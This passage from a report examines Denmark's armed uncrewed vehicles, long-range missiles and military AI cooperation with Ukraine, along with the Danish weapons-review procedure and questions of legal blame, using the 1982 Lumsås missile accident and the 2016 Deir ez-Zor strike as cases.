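In September 2026 the agency announced the purchase of nine more vehicles, the Dropla 4×4 from the Danish-Ukrainian company Dropla Tech, for training drone operators, including conscripts. These vehicles also came without a weapon mount. Krigeren's *Forsvaret køber ni Dropla-UGV'er til droneuddannelse* (2026) reports that the agency was looking into adding a remote weapon station. RBC-Ukraine's *Данія купила дев'ять НРК Dropla у компанії, яку заснували українці* explains that such a station lets a soldier aim and fire a machine gun from a safe distance. A human would therefore be in the loop.

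The agency has also shown interest in a much heavier remote-controlled system. A 2024 market notice, which theoderich, in *Dänemark*, copied to a military forum, describes a combat vehicle with a 35 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles that soldiers could control from another armoured vehicle 3 to 5 km away. The notice asked what industry could offer and was not an order.

### The armed Dropla 6×6

The Dropla 6×6 is the first uncrewed armed ground vehicle that Denmark has ordered, according to Defence24's *Armed unmanned ground systems for Denmark. In cooperation with Ukraine*. The order, reported in December 2026, covers one version with a machine gun on a remote weapon station developed in Ukraine and another with cameras and a laser rangefinder on a mast. The vehicles come with small reconnaissance drones. Defence24 reports that, according to the agency, a human always decides whether to use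 the weapon, and calls this "human-in-the-loop".

The drones can observe a target and pass information about it to the vehicle's weapon station. In outline, such a handover works like this:

1. The drone's camera shows an object behind a hedge, and a soldier or a program identifies it as a possible target.
2. The drone's position and the direction of its camera give the object's approximate coordinates.
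3. A radio link sends the coordinates to the weapon station.
4. The station, or the operator, turns the gun and its sight towards that point.
5. The operator looks at the picture and decides whether to fire.

The human decision the agency promises is the fifth step, which puts the operator in the loop. But someone or something else may already have chosen the target by then, and the first step determines how much judgment is left to the operator.

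It isn't clear how much of that first step the drones do themselves. Defence24 reports only that they observe targets and relay information. Portal Obronny's *Nowe bezzałogowce dla duńskiej armii. W ich opracowaniu pomogli Ukraińcy* reports that they can detect and identify targets independently and send the data straight to the weapon station. The agency's promise would hold whether a soldier finds the target in the drone's video or the drone's software picks it and the operator only approves. In the first case, human judgment enters at the start. The other case is level three on Sharkey's scale, a level he rejects.

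The handover can also lead the operator to fire at the wrong person even when the soldier watching the drone's video has identified the target correctly. Suppose the target is 600 m from the gun and the drone's coordinates are off by 10 m to one side. The gun then points about one degree away from the target, which may be enough to put a different person in the centre of the sight. The operator may fire at that person because she trusts the soldier's identification. She can prevent this by comparing the drone's picture with the one in the gun's sight, if she has both and enough time.

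Some companies use "human in the loop" to mean human control over more than the final decision to fire. Rheinmetall and Thales demonstrated an armed ground vehicle in Sweden in 2022, with a Danish delegation present. According to Defence Blog's *Rheinmetall successfully demos unmanned combat vehicle in Sweden*, the two companies used the term for an operator who has complete control "from target acquisition to final fire authorization". A drone that identified targets by itself would not meet this definition, even if the operator still had to fire the gun.

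The agency's statement is the clearest evidence of a level of control for any of these Danish weapons, but it covers only one order of vehicles for trials and does not commit Denmark to the same rule for missiles or later vehicles. It also leaves open whether the gun is physically unable to fire without an operator or the army simply requires one. This would matter if jamming cut the link and soldiers wanted to keep using the gun. If the software allowed automatic fire, the army could permit it by changing its rules. Otherwise, the gun would need new software and probably new tests.

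The operator does not have to be nearby. 24 Kanal's *Дансько-українська Dropla Tech випробувала наземний дрон 6×6 для евакуації поранених* describes a demonstration in Oksbøl in western Denmark, where Dropla showed its six-wheeled prototype rescuing a wounded soldier and another company presented a system for steering such a vehicle from Denmark, wherever the vehicle is. An operator hundreds of kilometres away can therefore be in the loop, but she depends entirely on cameras and the remote link to know what is happening around the vehicle.

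### Missiles and drones that fly far

On 22 October 2026, the Danish government announced that it would buy two types of long-range missile. The Joint Strike Missile, from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, is for Denmark's F-35 fighters. The Anthem is a land-based cruise missile that the American company Covenant makes in Germany. According to Blick, the defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, said the missiles would let Denmark strike back after an attack, including behind enemy lines. The British Alphawing, a long-range attack drone from Integrate DG, followed in early December.

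The Ministry of Defence has not disclosed how many Alphawings it is buying, what they cost or when they will arrive. Krigeren reports that the ministry cites operational and security reasons for keeping the scale of the purchase confidential. Bruus likewise gave no numbers, costs or delivery dates for the two missiles. These details would not establish the level of control, because a weapon may or may not have a human in the loop regardless of how many are bought.

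Kongsberg's description of a related missile, the Naval Strike Missile, gives some idea of what the crew does before launch. Denmark's frigates are getting this missile in place of the older Harpoon, with deliveries from 2025 to 2030, according to DSEI, which runs an arms fair in London. In the version fired from the coast, two operators at a console identify the target, plan the attack, verify it and engage, according to Kongsberg (2026). The computer calculates the route and sends the finished mission to the launcher. The Danish ships and aircraft may use different equipment, but if their crews also choose each target and order the launch, a human is in the loop.

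What happens after launch depends on how the weapon finds its target and whether it has a working data link. Suppose a missile flies 300 km at 900 km/h, which takes 20 minutes. If the target is a bridge, the missile can fly to coordinates that a planner chose, although a bus may have driven onto the bridge since launch. If the target is a warship sailing at 30 knots, it may move more than 18 km in that time, so the missile has to search for it and distinguish it from any other ship in the area.

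A slow attack drone makes the problem worse. At 200 km/h the same flight takes an hour and a half, so the information behind the launch is older by the time the drone arrives. With a data link, an operator could look again before impact and call off the attack, but without one the launch is the last human decision. A human is still in the loop if the weapon attacks the target that the crew chose, but out of it if the crew sends the weapon to search an area for anything that looks like a radar or a lorry.

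Whether a weapon is called an "attack drone" or a "cruise missile" therefore doesn't reliably indicate its level of control. Both can fly to a point that a human chose, and both could in principle carry software that looks for targets. The Alphawing's level of control depends on whether Danish forces will ever launch it without having chosen a particular target.

A strike deep inside Russia with these weapons could provoke a nuclear power, as the Russian ambassador pointed out when he criticised the purchase. Political leaders would therefore presumably want to authorise such a strike before an operator launched it. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, has said that the attack drones will be part of NATO's combined long-range capability, so an allied headquarters might propose a target for a Danish officer to approve. Her approval would add little human control if she received only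 coordinates, but much more if she also received recent pictures and could refuse.

### Access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs

In November 2026, Bruus and his Ukrainian counterpart, Yevhenii Khmara, signed a letter of intent on artificial intelligence. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the two countries plan to share experience, use AI tools and develop new ones from battlefield data, with help from their defence industries. In a separate agreement, Ukraine's defence ministry opened Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models, to a Danish centre for AI in defence. Denmark is one of the first partner countries to join the platform.

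Engineers train a model to recognise vehicles by showing it many pictures labelled with the correct answer, such as "tank" or "tractor", and adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. Ukraine has collected many such pictures during the war, which would be hard for Denmark to do in peacetime. The trained model takes a new picture and returns a label, usually with a confidence score.

Once the model has been trained to recognise tanks, other engineers and officers decide how to use it. It could mark a tank on an analyst's map, with no weapon involved. It could suggest the tank as a target to a gunner who must approve the shot, which puts her in the loop. Or it could steer a drone that attacks whatever the model recognises, with a human on the loop or out of it. So the agreements make it easier for Denmark to build autonomous weapons, but they are not evidence that it plans to.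 They would be just as useful for finding mines, which was Dropla's original work.

Battlefield data also have limits that Danish engineers would need to test for. A model trained on data from muddy fields in eastern Ukraine may do worse in snow in Greenland or on ships in the Baltic. Both armies in Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so recognising the type correctly doesn't establish whose tank it is. An operator who sees only the label "T-72" may not notice that the tank could be friendly.

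This could matter first for the reconnaissance drones that work with the Dropla 6×6. If Denmark gave them a model from Avengers Labs, the agency could still keep its promise that a human decides on every shot. The operator would stay in the loop but would more often be approving targets that software had found.

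## How does Danish law review such weapons and assign blame?

In Denmark, the agency that buys a weapon must also check whether the armed forces can use it lawfully. The agency may restrict the weapon's use, and if the weapon later hits the wrong target, those restrictions help establish who made a mistake. But a Danish missile accident in 1982 and an air strike in 2016 suggest that blame is hard to assign even when a weapon does not select its own targets.

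### From the first request to the contract

Denmark ratified Additional Protocol I in June 1982, which requires it to review new weapons, but for decades it had no formal procedure for doing so. *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger* (Yde, 2021) cites a 2001 reply in which the Ministry of Defence told the Danish Red Cross that it had left the task to the army, navy and air force. The ministry set rules in a circular, *Cirkulære om folkeretlig vurdering i forbindelse med udforskning, udvikling, erhvervelse eller valget* (Forsvarsministeriet, 2018), which took effect on 1 July 2018. The procurement agency, FMI, added an internal order later that year.

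Suppose the army wants a loitering munition that attacks military vehicles and their crews. The review would go roughly like this:

1. FMI assesses whether the munition needs a review and explains its answer to the ministry. If the purchase costs more than 60 million kroner (about €8 million), FMI must do this when it asks for permission to invite bids.
2. FMI assigns the munition to one of two levels. Level 1 is for launchers, guns, ships and aircraft, and for weapons designed only to hit equipment. Staff usually deal with these on paper at an annual meeting. Level 2 is for weapons designed to hit people, and may involve tests.
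3. FMI collects a technical description, which has to cover the munition's purpose, intended use, reliability, effect on the target and risks. Where relevant, it adds an assessment of the effects on the human body and on the environment.
4. Lawyers at the Defence Command advise on the law, and the military health service on injuries. Every authority under the ministry must lend experts if FMI asks.
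5. FMI concludes that the munition is lawful, lawful with restrictions, or unlawful.
6. If there are restrictions, FMI tells the ministry how it plans to communicate and enforce them. It also enters them in the armed forces' management system, where the units that use the munition can see them.

FMI may not sign the contract or approve the munition for operations until it has documented the result of the review. The circular does not expressly require a favourable result, but Yde, a legal researcher at the Royal Danish Defence College, thinks it is hard to read the circular any other way. This would make the Danish review stronger than the German, Belgian and Norwegian ones, which she describes as only advisory. The circular is less clear about timing, because another paragraph lets FMI complete the documentation as late as delivery, when Denmark may already have paid for much of the weapon.

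The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot find out whether FMI has restricted any of Denmark's current weapons.

The reviewers assess a weapon's normal and intended use, not every way soldiers might misuse it. A review that assumes an operator will approve each attack therefore doesn't establish that the munition is lawful without that approval. Yde thinks Denmark would need a new review if, for example, the navy bought an armed drone for use at sea and the army later wanted to use it on land. A change from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control should probably require a new review too, since it alters who selects the target.

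The two levels are poorly suited to autonomous weapons. A munition like Harpy, which attacks only radars, would apparently start at level 1 because its targets are equipment, even though civilians may be near the radar. FMI can move a weapon to level 2 if it turns out to be more problematic than expected, but only after someone notices the problem. Yde suggests a third level for every weapon that can select and engage targets without a human, however simple its software.

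### Why autonomy strains the review

In a traditional review, the reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon and then apply three general rules. The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and soldiers must be able to aim it at a specific military target. For a rifle this is usually enough, because the soldier who fires it decides whether the target is lawful. When software makes some of these decisions, the reviewers must also find out how well it makes them.

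Yde therefore wants to add distinction, proportionality and the possibility of human control to the criteria. Reviewers should test whether a munition meant to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones can do so, and whether an operator meant to stop it has enough information, enough time and a working stop button. Yde would also ask how easily an enemy could deceive the weapon, and whether the rules make clear who is responsible for what.

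The same reasoning applies to software that only recommends targets, because a human who relies on bad data may approve an unlawful attack. The circular covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Yde takes this to include programs that identify targets or estimate civilian harm. So Danish law already seems to require a review of software like Israel's Gospel.

Testing such systems is difficult because their behaviour depends on the setting, and reading the code of a trained model reveals little about what it will do. The reviewers therefore have to test the weapon in conditions like those in which Denmark would use it. Yde does not set a number of tests, but statistics can give a rough figure. If software makes a mistake with probability *e* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *e* is below 1%, the reviewers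 need about 300 tests without a mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. A computer simulation could run that many cheaply, but it may leave out conditions that cause the software to make mistakes in real use.

Software also changes after the purchase. A modified weapon needs a new review if the change can affect the purpose the weapon was designed for. One example in Yde's study is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a satellite-guided one. A new target-recognition model would probably require a review too, and the old tests would then be weak evidence of how the weapon performs. It is even harder to know when to review a weapon that keeps learning in use, because no one decides to modify it. Yde suggests monitoring such weapons or testing them at fixed intervals.

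These reviews take expertise that a small country struggles to keep. In *Autonome våbensystemer og kunstig intelligens i danske våbenscreeninger*, Yde writes that FMI puts together a new team for each review. This is flexible, but people who have learned how to test one system may not be there for the next. She suggests a standing committee, and cooperation with industry and other countries on tests.

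Her proposal to accept lower reliability from a weapon if a human monitors it or approves its targets is less convincing. She reasons that the human can catch the weapon's mistakes, but the Patriot shootdowns suggest that people often don't. The reviewers should therefore lower the standard only as far as tests with real operators justify. Yde's idea of testing the operator and the weapon together would provide that evidence.

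### Has Denmark changed the procedure?

The ministry promised to decide by July 2023 whether to revise the circular. Denmark's official legal database still listed the 2018 text as in force on 10 January 2026. That text has no third level and no special criteria for autonomous weapons. FMI can amend its internal order by itself, so it may have adopted some of Yde's ideas there.

The reviewers may not need new rules to apply her criteria, because the circular already requires them to consider any rule of international law that binds Denmark in armed conflict, including distinction and proportionality. But a busy team can leave the criteria out if they are not written down. Yde similarly found that FMI's report template had no heading for risks in use, although the circular requires reviewers to describe them.

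Yde wrote in 2021 that Denmark did not have to carry out all her recommendations at once, because some of the problems would take years or decades to appear. That was reasonable then, but Denmark has since ordered an armed ground vehicle and gained access to Ukraine's platform for training AI models.

### The Military Manual and the 2023 study

Denmark's Military Manual, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2016, explains international law to Danish forces on operations abroad. It describes in some detail which equipment Denmark has to review and under which rules. Yde found that it defines autonomous weapons in its glossary but doesn't discuss them in the chapter on weapons or anywhere else. She didn't use the manual's definition because it differs considerably from the usual ones.

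The manual's general rules still apply to the people who use such weapons. For example, before soldiers attack something that civilians normally use, they need reasonable grounds to believe that it is a military target. An officer can apply this rule when she approves an attack. If she is on the loop, the weapon's software has to assess the target instead, and the manual does not specify the degree of certainty required.

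Trabucco (2023), in *Folkeretten og dødbringende autonome våbensystemer*, summarises a study of the legal problems Denmark would face if it bought lethal autonomous weapons. She defines these as weapons that work without human intervention or supervision. Her findings are therefore mainly about out-of-the-loop weapons, while Yde's also cover supervised ones. According to Trabucco, AI makes it harder to comply with the law because its behaviour is hard to predict, it can be biased, and people cannot easily see how it reaches a result. She recommends testing weapons repeatedly during development.

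This is difficult if Denmark buys a finished product, so Trabucco would rather see it join development projects with allies. Danish officials could then influence the design and the data used to train the software. But a government that has spent years and a lot of money on a project may find it harder to reject the result, which would make an independent review all the more important.

Trabucco thinks that operators are unlikely to face criminal liability for what the weapon does, that command responsibility is hard to apply, and that companies will probably escape liability. Using such weapons would increase the risk that Denmark itself is held responsible. Her most unusual finding is that officials who help buy an unreliable weapon could be prosecuted. A prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty state of mind, which seems realistic if an official hid a bad test result but not if he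 honestly misread it.

Trabucco also warns that opponents of these weapons may sue the companies involved, which could deter small Danish technology firms. She recommends that the ministry agree with industry and researchers in advance on how to handle this risk, and that FMI and the ministry's legal office cooperate more closely. A Centre for Military Studies summary of the study lists a formal Danish policy as the first of its five recommendations.

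### The missile that hit Lumsås

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram was sailing from Aarhus to a NATO exercise. Commander Henning Olsen, the navy's leading expert on the American Harpoon anti-ship missile, was testing the launch system after replacing some parts. At 11:28 one of the missiles took off. It flew 34 km and exploded four minutes later among holiday homes at Lumsås in north-western Zealand.

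The main source here is Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*, a naval history page that lists both official inquiry reports among its sources but clearly sympathises with Olsen. The explosion destroyed four cottages and damaged about 130 others. Nobody was hurt, although a retired couple were only about 100 metres away. The day after the accident, NZPA's *Harpoon ‘hit’ in Zealand* reported tents and caravans about 250 metres from the burning cottages.

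The Harpoon can search for a ship with its own radar, but this one exploded before it started searching. No person or software had selected a target. The case is relevant because a human and a technical safeguard were both supposed to prevent a launch, and investigators had to decide which had failed.

According to the manual, nobody could launch a missile without a special key, and the key was in the captain's safe. Olsen admitted that he might have ignored some blinking lights that should have made him stop the test. The navy's judge advocate, its legal officer, told him the next day that technical faults had caused the launch. A week later the head of the Naval Material Command blamed human error instead.

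The government set up a commission court, a special court of inquiry, which reported in October 1983. It found that Olsen had acted against the manual, that his work had been superficial and that he had been irresponsible not to react to the lights. It called this an obvious dereliction of duty and did not blame the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, or anyone else.

Balsved objects that the court did not consider an earlier accident. In July 1981 an American destroyer, USS Coontz, accidentally launched a Harpoon during a similar test. McDonnell Douglas then warned the US Navy that this could happen if crews did not follow the procedures precisely, but the Danish navy did not hear about the warning. It suggests that Olsen's departure from the manual mattered, but also that the launch system was less safe than the manual claimed, and an expert who believes a launch is impossible without the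 key has less reason to worry about a warning light.

Many politicians also had doubts. According to Folketingstidende, the official report of parliament's proceedings, a Social Democrat said in a debate in the 1983–84 session that many details of the accident left members extremely unsure. The navy had meanwhile disconnected the cables to its Harpoon missiles, which was a more reliable safeguard than a rule in a manual.

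After strong criticism of the first report, a second commission court reported in July 1984. Balsved writes in one passage that the court still considered Olsen guilty and that he accepted the charge, but in another that it reduced the charges to "almost nothing". The court also found no basis for prosecuting anyone else, because the time limit in the Military Penal Code had expired.

Denmark later took legal action against McDonnell Douglas, which agreed to pay the amount the government had paid the cottage owners. The settlement is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Olsen was to blame, though it doesn't prove that the missile system was defective. Olsen fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone fairly well, but not perfectly, because he admitted that he might have made a mistake.

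### The air strike near Deir ez-Zor

On 17 September 2016, a coalition air strike near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria hit Syrian government soldiers instead of Islamic State. Two Danish F-16s took part, alongside American, British and Australian aircraft.

US Central Command published the findings of its investigation that November. Analysts had identified the group as Islamic State early on and then gave too little weight to signs that they were wrong. The investigators called this confirmation bias. They concluded that the attack was a mistake and did not break the law of armed conflict. Russian officers telephoned the coalition to warn it, but the attack continued for about half an hour before the right American officer took the message.

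The pilots were in the loop, but they relied on an identification that others had made and could hardly correct it from the air. Software might have helped by comparing the evidence without bias toward that first identification, or it might have made things worse by presenting the identification with a high confidence score.

### A mistake by a supervised weapon

Neither case involved a weapon with a human on the loop. A hypothetical case can show how Danish law might deal with one. A frigate protecting merchant ships has an automatic air-defence mode, which FMI has approved only for areas without civilian air traffic. The captain switches it on after a warning about drones, and the system mistakes a civilian rescue helicopter for a drone. The operator has 12 seconds to stop the attack, but she is checking another track, and the missile kills the helicopter's crew of four.

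The operator didn't know that the target was a civilian helicopter, so she has almost certainly not committed a war crime. A Danish prosecutor could still consider charging her with dereliction of duty, as in Olsen's case, because that offence doesn't require intent to harm. The present Military Penal Code, from 2005, seems to require at least gross negligence for such a charge. The charge might succeed if she ignored a clear civilian signal flashing on her screen, but it should probably fail if she had two tracks to check in 12 seconds.

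The captain is in a weaker position because he had more time. The law requires him to do everything feasible to check that targets are military and to prevent violations by his crew. If he knew about FMI's restriction and about the rescue flights, he ignored a risk that others had identified. This could well be gross negligence, but it would be a war crime only if he also had the necessary intent or knowledge. He is not liable as the operator's superior, since she committed no crime.

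If the restriction never reached the ship, the captain has a much better defence, and the investigators have to find out who failed to pass it on. The circular requires FMI to explain how it will communicate and enforce restrictions, so they can start with FMI's recommendation to the ministry. They may find that one official forgot to enter the restriction in the management system, or that several people each assumed someone else had done it. In the second case it may be impossible to convict anyone. The investigators also have to work quickly, or the time limit may protect the officials.

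These rules also apply in peacetime. In March 1984, parliament debated a proposal to limit the Military Penal Code to wartime (Folketingstidende, 1984). The defence minister opposed it, arguing that the navy and air force carry out tasks in peacetime that resemble those in war. Guarding a ship against drones when no war has been declared is one such task.

Even if no Dane is guilty, the crew's families could try to show that the frigate or the authorities behind it did not take all feasible precautions. FMI's restriction would be strong evidence, because it proves that Danish officials foresaw the danger. But the review is confidential, so the families might never learn of the restriction.

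### When an ally identifies the target

Responsibility is harder to assign if an allied ship detected the helicopter and labelled it as a hostile drone. Denmark is still responsible for what its frigate does, and it cannot simply blame the ally if the Danish crew had time to check the label and didn't. But if the label came from a normally reliable ship and there was no time to check it, a court might find that the crew had taken all feasible precautions.

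The ally can reply that it did not fire. A state that helps another break the law is generally responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful. The ally honestly believed the helicopter was a drone. The families may therefore lose their claims against both states, although they might have won against a single state that had made both mistakes.

Danish prosecutors can question the Danish operator and seize the frigate's records, but they cannot force an ally to hand over classified data or make its analysts testify. This tempts investigators to focus on the operator. Denmark could reduce the problem by agreeing with its allies on access to records before it joins an operation.

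Coalition members often have another safeguard in planned air strikes. A national officer at headquarters can refuse a mission for that country's aircraft. This "red card" lets Denmark apply its own law and policy to each target. It helps little when the target has been misidentified and the officer sees the same evidence as everyone else, and it cannot work when a ship has only 12 seconds to respond.

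The weapons review may have a similar blind spot. Denmark must do its own review even if an ally has already reviewed the weapon, and it must generally also review weapons that its troops borrow on a mission. Yde argues that the review may also have to cover outside data sources that the weapon depends on. For the frigate, these could include the ally's radar and the software that labels its tracks. An ally is unlikely to let Danish officials test these, so the reviewers may have to approve a weapon without knowing how often the data it receives is wrong.
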